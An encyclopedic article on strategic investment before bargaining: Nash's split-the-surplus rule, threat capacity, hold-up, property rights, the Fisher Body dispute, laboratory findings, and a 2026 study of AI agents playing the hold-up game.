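# Strategic investment in threats and outside options before bargaining

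## How a party's fallback sets its share of a bargain

People, firms and states often spend resources to strengthen their position before they negotiate. An employee might get a job offer from a rival firm, a manufacturer might fill its warehouses before a labour contract expires, and a government might buy weapons during a border dispute. The spender gets better terms in the later agreement because it could now do better without a deal, or because the other side would now do worse without one. Economists, political scientists, legal scholars and biologists have all studied versions of this problem. A recurring difficulty in their work is that a purchase that benefits one party can leave everyone poorer when all parties make it.

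Most of this work uses a theory of bargaining that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. If a house is worth 300,000 to its owner and 340,000 to a buyer, any price in between leaves both better off, and the two have a gain of 40,000 to divide. Nash set the outcome in which the two do not cooperate apart from all the others. Economists now call it the disagreement point; a plainer word is fallback, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

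A party's fallback often depends on an outside option, an alternative it can take by leaving the negotiation, such as another buyer or employer. But talks can also fail without anyone leaving. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the fallback that matters during a strike over wages is what the firm and the workers each receive while the strike lasts.

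Outside options are a routine part of pay negotiations. Caldwell and Haegele (2025) asked 772 German firms about their bargaining strategies and found that most were willing to bargain with individual workers over pay. They also surveyed nearly 10,000 full-time workers and found that workers rejected most outside offers and stayed at their old firm. Some of those offers may still have helped the workers, because an offer can give leverage even if it is never accepted. Leverage here means a better share that comes from a better fallback for oneself or a worse one for the other side.

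### The split-the-surplus rule

Nash asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should expect to get. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that bargainers in symmetrical positions do equally well, and that the result stay the same if deals they would not have chosen are removed. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks meets these requirements. When they can pay each other in money and value each unit of it equally, both gain the same amount over their fallbacks.

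Write T for the total that agreement yields, and d₁ and d₂ for the two fallbacks. Agreement adds a surplus of T − d₁ − d₂, and party 1 receives its own fallback plus half of that surplus:

x₁ = d₁ + ½(T − d₁ − d₂) = ½(T + d₁ − d₂)

Raising party 1's own fallback by one unit therefore raises its payoff by half a unit. Party 1 is sure of the extra unit, but the surplus shrinks by one, and party 1 loses its half of that. Lowering the rival's fallback by one unit also raises party 1's payoff by half a unit, because the surplus grows by one and party 1 gets half of the increase. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) note in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that all the well-known bargaining solutions agree on these two effects when the parties are risk-neutral.

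The rule also follows from a model of haggling, so it does not depend on treating the division as an abstract problem of fairness. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled parties who take turns making offers and want to settle because they dislike delay or fear that the talks will break down. As those pressures become negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

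### A worked example

Suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree, and each has a fallback of 20. The surplus is 60, and if they split it equally, each gets 20 + 30 = 50. Now suppose one party pays 5 before talks begin to raise its fallback to 40. The surplus falls to 40, and that party's share rises to 40 + 20 = 60, which leaves it 55 after the payment. The other party gets 40.

If both pay, both fallbacks are 40 and the surplus is 20. Each receives 50, as before, and nets 45. The table gives the net results, with party A's first.

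| | B does not pay | B pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not pay** | 50, 50 | 40, 55 |
| **A pays 5** | 55, 40 | 45, 45 |

A does better by paying to improve its fallback, whatever B does. If B doesn't pay, A gets 55 instead of 50; if B pays, A gets 45 instead of 40. B faces the same choice, so if both reason correctly, each ends up with 45 when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the division, so the two improvements cancel out and the parties have spent 10 units without changing it.

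The same table also describes a very different purchase, in which A spends 5 on the means to push B's fallback from 20 down to 0. The surplus is now 80, so A receives 20 + 40 = 60, or 55 after subtracting the 5 it spent, and B receives 40. If both parties buy the means to harm each other, both fallbacks fall to 0 and each party gets 50, or 45 net. As long as the parties always agree, they have no reason under the formula to prefer one purchase to the other.

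If talks fail, two parties who have both strengthened their own fallbacks get 40 each, before subtracting the price of the investment. Two parties who have both bought the means to harm each other, and use them, get nothing. Stronger fallbacks therefore make failure less damaging and agreement less valuable, while the means to harm do the opposite. If each side raised its own fallback to 50, there would be nothing left to gain from a deal.

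### Useful, defensive and harmful investment

Some spending before a negotiation enlarges the total. Suppose A could instead put its 5 into a better machine that raises the total from 100 to 108. The pair would be 3 units richer, but with fallbacks still at 20, each would receive 54, and A would net 49, less than if it had done nothing. Economists call this hold-up, where B bargains for part of the value after A has sunk the cost. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), buyers played by AI models offered at most 1,000 dollars for a unit worth 22,000 that the seller had already paid to adapt. Under this rule, a party can lose by making an investment that creates wealth and gain by making an equally expensive one that only moves it.

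Spending that only strengthens the investor's own fallback adds nothing to the deal, but it has some value as insurance, as when a second supplier is available if the first one walks out. Threat capacity, the means to harm the other side if it does not agree, lacks even that value if it can only do harm. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), "The power to hurt is bargaining power." He argued that hurting someone gains nothing directly, but works by making the victim want to avoid it. A successful threat therefore does not have to be carried out, and threat capacity can earn its whole return without being used.

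In *A Model for the Capability Approach*, Parikh (2025) gives the example of Sona, who bought a car for 500 dollars and offers it for 600 to Ravi, who values it at 900. Ravi would gain 300 from the sale and Sona would gain 100. Ravi then acquires a gun and demands the car for nothing. If Sona gives in, Ravi gains 900 and Sona loses 500; if Sona refuses, Sona loses 1,000. The gun creates no value, since their combined gain is 400 whether Sona sells the car or surrenders it, before subtracting the cost of the gun. Ravi would still profit from the gun by splitting the surplus under Nash's rule instead of demanding everything, because lowering Sona's fallback by 1,000 raises Ravi's gain by 500.

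Nash's 1950 theory did not cover threats because it assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

On a competing view, an outside option changes the price only if it beats the offer on the table. In the example, raising a party's outside option from 20 to 40 would then achieve nothing, because the party already expects 50 and would not leave for 40. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well against the conventional one. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, attribute the difference to timing. The conventional results hold if a party can benefit from its alternative while it negotiates, but outcomes can be very different if taking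 the alternative ends the talks.

### Four conditions

The wasteful spending in the 100-unit example results from particular assumptions and is not inevitable. Whether a party gains by investing in its position depends on how strongly its share depends on the fallbacks, what the capacity costs, whether the other side believes the threat, and whether it can respond before talks begin.

People respond to fallbacks, though usually by less than the rule predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 participants bargain in pairs over 10 pounds. Each participant first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and every correct string added 15 pence to that person's fallback. In one version of the game, the two sides made a single simultaneous demand and got only their fallbacks if the demands were incompatible. In the other, they could exchange proposals for two minutes. The rule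 implies that the two fallbacks have a combined effect of 1, half from one's own and half from the rival's. When neither fallback exceeded half the money, participants were strongly drawn to an equal split, and the combined effect was about 0.27 with single demands and 0.67 with proposals. When one person's fallback was above 5 pounds, so an equal split would give that person less than their fallback, the effects rose to 0.70 and 0.82, and to 0.87 among pairs who exchanged proposals and reached agreement.

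These numbers affect whether investing in a fallback is worthwhile. Under the full rule, raising a fallback from 20 to 40 gains a party 10 units and costs 5. If own and rival fallbacks count equally, a combined effect of 0.67 reduces the gain to about 6.7, which is still more than the cost. With a combined effect of 0.27, the gain is only 2.7, so a party that understood its opponent would not invest.

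Wages respond much less to a better fallback. Four reforms in Austria between 1976 and 2001 raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not for others. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) compared the wage growth of the two groups and found that wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit. A standard Nash model predicted 24 to 48 cents. Wages barely moved even for workers hired out of unemployment, who had no current job to use as leverage. The weak response therefore can't be fully explained by the possibility that an employed worker's real fallback is a competing job offer rather than unemployment. The result seriously challenges the assumption that every improvement in a fallback changes the price.

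Under the split-the-surplus rule, an investment is worth making if it costs less than half of the change it makes in either party's fallback. If a 20-unit change cost 12, neither party in the example would buy it, and both would keep their 50. Penalties count against an investment in the same way. In Parikh's example, the law can restore the honest sale if the prospect of prison makes threatening Sona worth less to Ravi than the 300 he would get from buying the car.

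A fallback that the other side cannot observe may bring no leverage. Anyone can claim to have another buyer, and a listener who cannot check the claim has little reason to concede anything because of it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that if two parties divide a sum of money and each privately knows its own fallback, their expected payoffs cannot depend on those fallbacks under any procedure that always reaches an efficient outcome. Secret preparation would then earn nothing in the agreement itself. Threats of harm have a further weakness, which is that carrying them out may not benefit the threatener. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein observe that an opponent can dismiss a threat as bombast unless the threatener would want to carry it out once defied. In the car example, Ravi gains nothing by hurting Sona after she refuses.

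Timing can change the result even when the threat is cheap and believable. The table assumes that neither party can react to the other's purchase. If each can instead see any purchase and match it before talks open, the first to buy can expect 45, since the other will match. Each then has a reason to stay at 50 as long as the other does. But a party that can buy in secret and reveal the purchase as the talks open, or buy at the last moment, still gets 55 because the other can no longer respond.

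## The hold-up problem and too little investment in shared ventures

Hold-up can prevent investments that would make both sides of a deal richer. Suppose a supplier is about to sell a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium. The unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium as it stands. For $8,000, the supplier can adapt it to fittings in the aquarium's tank walls, which would raise its value to $22,000. The adaptation would add $12,000 in value, so the two together would gain $4,000. But it would be useless to any other customer. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it.

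Agreeing in advance on a higher price for an adapted unit works only if a court can tell whether the supplier adapted it. In the standard model the aquarium can see this but no court can verify it, so the supplier can't enforce the higher price. It has to spend the 8 before negotiating. By then the money is gone whether or not there is a sale, so the aquarium has no reason to take it into account.

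If they split the gains from the sale equally, an unadapted unit sells for 5 and an adapted one for 11. The supplier earns 5 if it leaves the unit alone and 11 − 8 = 3 if it adapts it. A supplier that foresees this does not adapt the unit, and the aquarium ends up with 5 when it could have had 11. The aquarium would promise a better price in advance, but it faces what economists call a commitment problem. The supplier has no reason to believe the promise, because the aquarium would gain by breaking it once the supplier had spent the money.

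More generally, let c be the cost of adapting, and let L and H be the unit's value to the buyer without and with the adaptation. The supplier pays all of c but receives only half of the increase in value, so it adapts only if

½(H − L) > c

The pair gains whenever H − L > c. Here H − L is 12, so any adaptation costing between 6 and 12 would make the pair richer, but the supplier won't pay for it. If the supplier could choose how much to spend, it would stop once another dollar added less than two dollars of value.

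The split-the-surplus rule gives the same answer and makes the role of the fallback clearer. Adapting raises the total, net of its cost, from 10 to 14. It also lowers the supplier's fallback from 0 to −8, because if the talks fail the supplier has paid for an adaptation that nobody else wants. The supplier's payoff therefore changes by ½(4 − 8) = −2. If the aquarium can make a take-it-or-leave-it final offer, it can offer almost nothing, and the supplier loses nearly the whole 8.

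### Opportunism and ownership

The modern use of the term goes back to Victor Goldberg. As *The holdup game* (2020) recounts, Goldberg wrote in 1976 that a firm can choose among several suppliers before it picks a site for its plant, but that afterwards one supplier may be able to "hold up" the firm. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, turned the idea into a theory of why firms buy their suppliers. They argued that the more value an asset would lose by moving to its next-best user, the more its current user can gain by reneging on the owner, and the more likely one firm is to own both sides of the relationship. Newspaper publishers, for example, generally own their presses, because a paper has to come out on time and a distant press is little use. Book publishers generally don't, since they plan further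 ahead and can use a printer almost anywhere.

Either side can hold up the other. A newspaper can cut the rent it pays for a press that has no other local customer, but the owner of the press can threaten to withdraw it just before the paper is due. Klein and colleagues noted that a publisher who fears this may pay for standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having.

Oliver Williamson developed a similar theory in books published in 1975 and 1985, with more emphasis on opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein, in *Asset specificity and holdups*, objects that hold-up can happen without deceit, as it does in the aquarium example. It requires only an event that the contract does not cover and a party whose reputation is not valuable enough to stop it from using the event to get better terms.

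Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and then Hart and John Moore (1990), described the role of ownership more exactly in what economists now call the property-rights theory of the firm. No contract covers everything, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Ownership therefore affects what each side can do if talks fail, which in turn affects how much of the return on an investment each side can expect to keep.

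Suppose the supplier also owned the tanks. If the talks failed, it could bring in another operator and would earn, say, 6 with an adapted unit and nothing with an unadapted one. Adapting would now lower its fallback by only 2, and its payoff would rise by ½(4 − 2) = 1, so it would adapt. But the aquarium's managers would have less reason to train their staff to work with the tanks, because they could now lose access to them. In the theory, ownership of an asset therefore goes to the party whose investment matters more, even though the other party will then invest less. A merger does not end the bargaining, because the former owners of the business can still hold back their effort or leave.

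This argument assumes that every improvement in a fallback changes the price. By De Meza and Lockwood's point about timing, if the supplier has to end the talks to bring in another operator, an alternative worth 6 is no threat when the aquarium is already prepared to pay 11. The price stays at 11, the supplier still nets 3, and owning the tanks has not made it more willing to adapt. Full ownership also may not be the best arrangement. *Property Rights* (2023) finds that the best way to encourage investment often includes an option to own, which lets a party take control of a resource by paying a price set in advance.

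### The dispute over Fisher Body

The best-known example of hold-up in economics is the dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, though it may not have been a case of hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. According to Klein and colleagues, this exclusive arrangement protected Fisher's investment in specialised machinery but left General Motors exposed. Demand for closed bodies then grew quickly. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 the two companies merged.

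Ronald Coase, who had founded this branch of economics with a 1937 article on why firms exist, re-examined the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He pointed out that General Motors already owned 60 percent of Fisher Body and bought only the remaining 40 percent in 1926. (Klein and colleagues had mentioned the earlier purchase in a footnote, but thought that the Fisher brothers had kept control.) He also found that Fisher had not located its plants far from General Motors, and he found no evidence of a hold-up. Coase had considered the hold-up theory as early as 1932, on a tour of American factories, but dropped it after businessmen told him that a customer could simply buy the specialised equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm with much equipment specific to General Motors cars, supplied the company with frames for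 decades without a hold-up.

Other historians of the case agree with Coase. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, describe a relationship of trust before the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, finds that General Motors mainly feared that the Fisher brothers would leave. Owning the company did not remove that danger. In 1934, eight years after the merger, William du Pont described a threat by the brothers to leave together as "almost a hold up".

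Klein now accepts that all the plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 stood next to General Motors plants, and argues instead that the hold-up lay in how the companies paid for them. In this revised account, Fisher resisted building the plants until General Motors agreed to put up half of the extra capital. The price formula included a margin meant to give Fisher a return on its own capital. The formula stayed the same after General Motors began contributing, so Fisher's profits rose at General Motors' expense. General Motors could not switch to another supplier because it had signed an exclusive contract.

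The case is weak evidence of underinvestment on either reading, because Fisher built the plants in the right places. The main waste Klein identifies is a delay in 1925–26, when Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit while the companies argued over a new plant in Flint. If Klein is right, the case is more useful for showing that a contract written to protect one party from hold-up can let that party hold up the other. Klein also cites studies of many firms, which are stronger evidence for the general theory. They confirm that common ownership is more likely where relationship-specific investments are larger.

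### Contracts, renegotiation and repeated dealing

The simplest remedy, a price fixed in advance, does not help the aquarium and its supplier. If the aquarium must pay 15 whatever it receives, the supplier delivers an unadapted unit and saves the 8 that adapting it would cost. The aquarium would then lose 5, so it refuses to sign.

An option contract does better. Suppose the aquarium may buy the unit for 15 after seeing whether the supplier has adapted it, and no other sale is possible. The aquarium will pay 15 for an adapted unit, which is worth 22, but not for an unadapted one, which is worth 10. The supplier must therefore adapt the unit to sell it, and each side earns 7. The option price must be above both the cost of adapting and the value of the unadapted unit, and below the value of the adapted one. At a price of 9, for example, the aquarium would buy even an unadapted unit, so adapting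 would only add to the supplier's costs.

The protection disappears if the aquarium can let the option lapse and then negotiate from scratch. With an equal split, the price of an adapted unit falls back to 11, and the supplier is again better off not adapting. It is hard to rule out such a negotiation in advance, because both sides would gain from a new deal once the option has lapsed.

Economists disagree about how much damage renegotiation does. Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, show that the damage depends largely on who takes the last step in the trade. In one of their examples, a design firm creates a logo and the client decides whether to put it on its website. An option contract can then secure the investment even though the parties are free to renegotiate, because the client can still use the option if the talks fail. Similarly, if the aquarium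 could return to its option after haggling, the supplier could turn down 11, knowing that the aquarium would rather pay 15 than go without a unit worth 22. But when the investor takes the last step, as when an advertising agency designs a poster and then decides whether to put it up on its own billboard, no contract can bring about an investment that costs more than the agency could win by bargaining.

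Evans (2008), in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, also finds that an option that never expires can support efficient investment, though only as one of several possible outcomes. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, defend option contracts by arguing that a seller need not believe a buyer who threatens to act inefficiently just to get a better price.

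It also matters whose position the investment improves. If the supplier's spending lowered its own production costs, an ordinary contract for a fixed quantity could be enough. Edlin and Reichelstein explain why in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*. If it turns out to be best to trade more than the contract requires, the parties bargain over the extra amount and the investor loses part of its return, a "holdup tax". If trading less is best, the investor's rights under the contract give it a return on capacity that nobody needs, a "breach subsidy". With a well-chosen quantity, the two effects cancel out on average. This fails when both sides invest and courts award only damages for lost profit, although an order to carry out the contract can still work under some conditions. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* reaches a related result for option contracts,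 which succeed if the investment strengthens the investor's own bargaining position enough to outweigh the hold-up. The aquarium's supplier has no such advantage, because its spending benefits only the buyer.

Parties who expect to meet again may not need a contract that a court can enforce. Suppose the aquarium informally promises 15 for each adapted unit. Paying 11 instead saves it 4 once. If the supplier then refuses ever to adapt again, the aquarium earns 5 instead of 7 on every later deal, so it does better to keep its promise if it expects more than two further deals. As Klein and colleagues observed, this reasoning fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. The aquarium would break its promise in that deal, so the supplier would not adapt for it. The aquarium would then have no future gains to lose by breaking its promise in the deal before, and so on back to the first.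 A firm that can sell its good name still has something to lose in the last deal. Repeated dealing also works less well if the parties reopen their understandings. In *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, Goldlücke and Kranz model relationships in which the parties sometimes negotiate anew and treat earlier informal agreements as bygones. Stable cooperation and ordinary hold-up are the two extremes of their model.

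Even without a promise, the problem may be smaller than the basic model implies. In that model, the supplier can invest only once, before talks begin. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let both parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough.

### How people respond to hold-up

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) tested several of these contracts in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. The experiment used the amounts from the aquarium example, in euros, and each pair played once. Without a contract, the buyer saw whether the seller had invested and then made a single offer. A buyer who cared only about money would offer almost nothing, so the seller should never invest.

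Without a contract, sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs. With an option that ruled out any other sale, they invested in 90.9%. With an option that the buyer could decline in order to offer its own price, they invested in 67.2%, even though in theory this renegotiable option is worth no more to the seller than no contract.

A sense of fairness could explain why some sellers risk investing without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that it does not explain the increase in investment under the renegotiable option, because the buyer is just as free to set the price in both cases. They suggest instead that people treat the contract as a reference point. Once they have signed one that mentions 15, the seller may feel entitled to about 15, and the buyer may hesitate to offer much less.

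People sometimes do behave as the theory predicts. The Economics Network describes a classroom experiment on hold-up in which backward induction, or reasoning from the last move to the first, predicted the players' choices well.

### The same game between AI agents

In October 2026, Junwei Yao and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents in place of people, in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent received the full rules, was told to maximise the profit of the company it represented, and saw the other agent's moves but not its reasoning. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, half of them with the amounts tripled, and ran each one under five sets of terms with three pairings (Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol selling to Sol), for a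 total of 1,440 games.

Four of the five sets of terms came from Hoppe and Schmitz. The fifth, a control, had no contract but described 15 as a commonly quoted price, to test whether merely mentioning a number would change behaviour. The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller invested.

| Terms | What the buyer can do after the seller's decision | Investment in theory | People | AI agents |
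|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Offer any price | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Offer any price, having read that 15 is common | No | – | 0% |
| Fixed price | Nothing; the sale takes place at 15 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | Buy at 15, or not at all | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buy at 15, or offer any price | No | 67.2% | 0% |

Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. Under the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused. One Opus seller gave the textbook reason for its choice under the renegotiable option: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

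No seller adapted without a binding option, so the games could not show how a buyer would treat one that had. Yao and colleagues told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. These were the buyers who offered at most 1 for a unit worth 22, and none of them used the renegotiable option to buy at 15. If sellers had accepted such offers, adapting would have left them worse off by 7.8 to 8 on average, almost the full cost of adapting, so they were right not to adapt without a binding option.

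An instruction to maximise profit might produce this behaviour by itself, so the researchers deleted it and also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. One of the two wordings of the rules still described the payoffs as profit, but investment was the same under both.

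The researchers also used new numbers to test whether the models were working out the payoffs or just repeating the familiar lesson that options protect investment. In one set of games, the option price was above the cost of adapting but below the value of the unadapted unit, so the buyer would buy whether or not the seller adapted, and adapting was a waste. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted. In another set, adapting would have won the sale but at a loss. Only nine of those games reached the seller's decision, all with Opus selling, and again no seller adapted. The agents were evidently responding to the payoffs, although the second set provides little evidence for Opus and none for Sol.

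In a separate test, the buyer was the investor and faced a simple pricing program. Opus and Sol invested when they could name the price but not when the program named it, and they chose the most profitable investment level in all 768 decisions. Smaller models did much worse when they could name the price. Given only the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of 89 out of a possible 137, mostly by offering far more than the minimum the program would have accepted.

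In these games, a renegotiable option would not have protected a company that sent such an agent to deal with another company's agent, while a binding option worked every time. But the games left out much of what restrains hold-up elsewhere. Each game was a single encounter, and the prompts stated this, so neither reputation nor future business could matter. The buyer always had the last word on price when the terms left it open. Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Opus never played against itself. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human participants had different incentives and a different interface.

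The rules also stated that a buyer who declined the option could not return to it. In Watson and Wignall's analysis, the kind of option that protects the seller stays open while the parties bargain, so the experiment did not test it. Agents that follow the payoffs as closely as these did should invest under a contract with that kind of option, even with renegotiation allowed.

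## Spending too much on general-purpose assets to strengthen an outside option

Hold-up discourages a supplier from doing work that only one customer can use. Bargaining with that customer can also lead the supplier to spend too much on general-purpose assets, which strengthen its outside option because they keep their value with other partners.

Take the aquarium and its supplier again, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The unadapted unit is worth 10 to the aquarium and sells for 5. Now suppose the supplier can buy tools that would let it sell the unit elsewhere, and that preparing an outside sale worth u costs u²/16. Under the split-the-surplus rule the price becomes u + ½(10 − u), so the supplier earns

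5 + ½u − u²/16

Each unit of u raises the price by half a unit, so the supplier keeps buying tools until adding another unit of u would cost half a unit, which happens at u = 4. The tools cost 1 and raise the price to 7, so the supplier nets 6 instead of 5, and the aquarium keeps 3. The supplier still sells to the aquarium, so the tools go unused and the pair ends up with 9 instead of 10. If the aquarium spends as much on an equally good alternative of its own, the price returns to 5 and each side nets 4.

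Many investments raise both the value of the agreement and the investor's own fallback. Suppose one unit of investment adds a to the first and b to the second. The pair gains a, but the investor gains ½(a + b). The investor spends too little if b is smaller than a, as with the adapted unit, and too much if b is larger, as with the tools. If a and b are equal, as when a worker pays for a course that is equally useful at every firm, the investor spends the right amount.

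A party has a stronger incentive to overspend on its fallback when it has less bargaining power. A supplier that gets a share s of the surplus would gain 1 − s from each unit increase in the value of its fallback, and would spend 4(1 − s)² on tools. Its spending would rise from 1 with an equal split to 4 with no bargaining power. But if prices barely respond to fallbacks, as Austrian wages barely respond to unemployment benefits, the supplier has little reason to buy the tools.

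### Rent-seeking and the boundaries of the firm

In *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, Gibbons (2004) distinguishes two accounts of where the waste occurs. In the property-rights theory, the parties bargain efficiently after they invest, so any waste comes from their investment choices, as with the supplier's idle tools.

In the rent-seeking theory, which Gibbons traces to Williamson and to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, the parties waste resources on the haggling itself. They compete for the difference between an asset's value in its present use and its value in its next-best use. Ownership matters because a single owner can settle the dispute by giving an order.

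Gibbons illustrates the haggling with a model by the economist Gordon Tullock. Two parties buy lottery tickets for a prize of $100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the tickets. In equilibrium each party spends $25, because at that point another dollar spent on tickets adds a dollar to its expected winnings. Each wins half the time, as it would have if neither had spent anything, so their combined spending, half the value of the prize, is wasted, and a bigger prize leads to more waste.

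If one party controls both sides' decisions, it has no rival and can win by spending very little. By that reasoning one giant firm should own everything, so the theory also needs an account of the disadvantages of common ownership. Gibbons finds that nobody had fully formalised that account. He objects to simply assuming a separate disadvantage from bureaucracy, because employees compete for influence inside firms too, and an owner can't buy control of their skills.

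This weakens some of the statistical support for the hold-up theory. Many economists take the link between relationship-specific investments and common ownership as a sign that such investments make dealings between firms more wasteful. Gibbons points out that the same pattern could appear if these investments made dealings inside a firm less wasteful, and the usual tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

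### Joint ownership as a restraint

In the standard property-rights theory, joint ownership lets each owner veto any use of the asset, so neither can fall back on using it alone. Schmitz (2013), in *Bargaining position, bargaining power, and the property rights approach*, shows that joint ownership is never strictly best when people invest only in their own relationship-specific skills, even if one side is a much stronger bargainer. Giving the asset to one party would increase that party's incentive to invest without reducing the other's.

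Cai (2003), in *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership*, reaches a different conclusion by letting the parties choose between specific and general investments. Suppose the supplier's engineers have time for only one project, which costs 2 either way. Slightly adapting the unit would add 6 to the value of the deal. Refitting the workshop for other customers would add 8 to the supplier's fallback and nothing to the deal. If the supplier owns the workshop, it gains ½(6) − 2 = 1 from adapting the unit and ½(8) − 2 = 2 from refitting, so it refits. If the aquarium is a joint owner and can veto outside work, the supplier gains nothing from refitting, so it adapts the unit. The pair then gains 4 in total instead of losing 2.

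The argument holds only if the two kinds of investment are substitutes, as when they compete for the same engineers, and the parties end up trading with each other. Cai finds that joint ownership is again a poor choice when the investments are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

In another model, Schmitz lets the parties invest in physical assets instead of skills. Joint ownership can then be best only if the investments are not very relationship-specific. If the parties can choose how specific the investments are, and one party's investments are more productive, they agree to make that party the sole owner.

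### When an outside option has to be binding

On the competing view, an outside option changes the price only if it is binding, meaning that it beats what the party would get anyway. The supplier would then gain nothing from an outside sale worth less than 5, but above 5 each extra unit would raise the price by a full unit instead of half. If the supplier bought tools, its best plan would be to spend 4 on them to get an outside sale worth 8. That would leave it with 4, less than the 5 it would get without tools, so it would buy none. If the tools cost half as much, the same plan would leave it with 6, and the supplier would again gain from wasteful spending on them.

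The competing view can also reverse the effect of ownership. *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (De Meza and Lockwood, 2003) gives the example of a skipper and a chef who plan a luxury cruise. The skipper can raise the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100 by researching charts, at a personal cost of 11. Working alone, the skipper could earn 50 with the yacht, or 60 after the research, but 20 without the yacht. The chef could earn 50 alone with the yacht and 20 without it. The table shows the skipper's income without and with the research, before subtracting its cost.

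| Owner of the yacht | Every fallback counts | Only a binding outside option counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Skipper** | 55 → 70: does the research | 50 → 60: does not |
| **Chef** | 25 → 35: does not | 30 → 50: does the research |

In the right-hand column, a skipper who owns the yacht gets exactly what the skipper could earn alone, because that is more than half the revenue. The research raises that amount by only 10. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef gets 50 with or without the research, so the skipper keeps the whole 20 that the research adds.

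De Meza and Lockwood doubt that ownership usually weakens the incentive to invest. They argue that much of what people invest stays in the asset after they leave. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel so that the yacht can reach more ports. This brings the total cost to 16 and adds 10 to what either owner could earn alone. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef can now demand 60 of the 100, so the skipper gains only 10 from investing, less than the cost. If the skipper owns it, the skipper's income rises from 50 to 70, so the skipper invests. Ownership again encourages investment, even though outside options matter only when they bind.

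Laboratory tests give this view partial support. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments*, varied what investors would receive without a trade. In theory, a higher payment should leave investment unchanged if every fallback affects the bargain, but may reduce it if only binding options do. Comparisons between conditions broadly matched the predictions, although participants invested more on average than the theory implied. Erlei and Siemer (2014), in *Endogenous Property Rights in a Hold-up Experiment*, repeated the experiment and describe the original result as only a partial confirmation.

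*Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) tested the case in which the party that does not invest has a binding outside option. In theory, the investor then keeps all of any extra value and invests efficiently, but participants invested less than that. When the option was not binding, hold-up was milder than predicted. Whether the option was binding therefore mattered less than predicted.

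### Investments that signal a hidden outside option

So far each side has known the other's alternatives. In *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, Goldlücke and Schmitz (2011) consider a seller who knows what fraction of a product's value it could get without the buyer. The buyer doesn't know this fraction, but sees how much the seller has invested in the product and then makes a single offer. A seller with a good alternative invests more because it can count on a larger part of the return, so a seller with a poor alternative may invest as much to make the buyer think it has a good one.

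For example, suppose that creating a product worth i costs the seller i²/20. Without the buyer, a weak seller could get 20% of the product's value and a strong seller 60%. If the buyer knew the seller's type, it would offer that percentage, so weak sellers would create products worth 2 and strong sellers products worth 6. If the buyer can't tell them apart and at most half of sellers are weak, every seller creates a product worth 6 and the buyer offers them all 60%. By imitating strong sellers, weak sellers raise their investment towards the efficient level of 10, and every sale still goes through.

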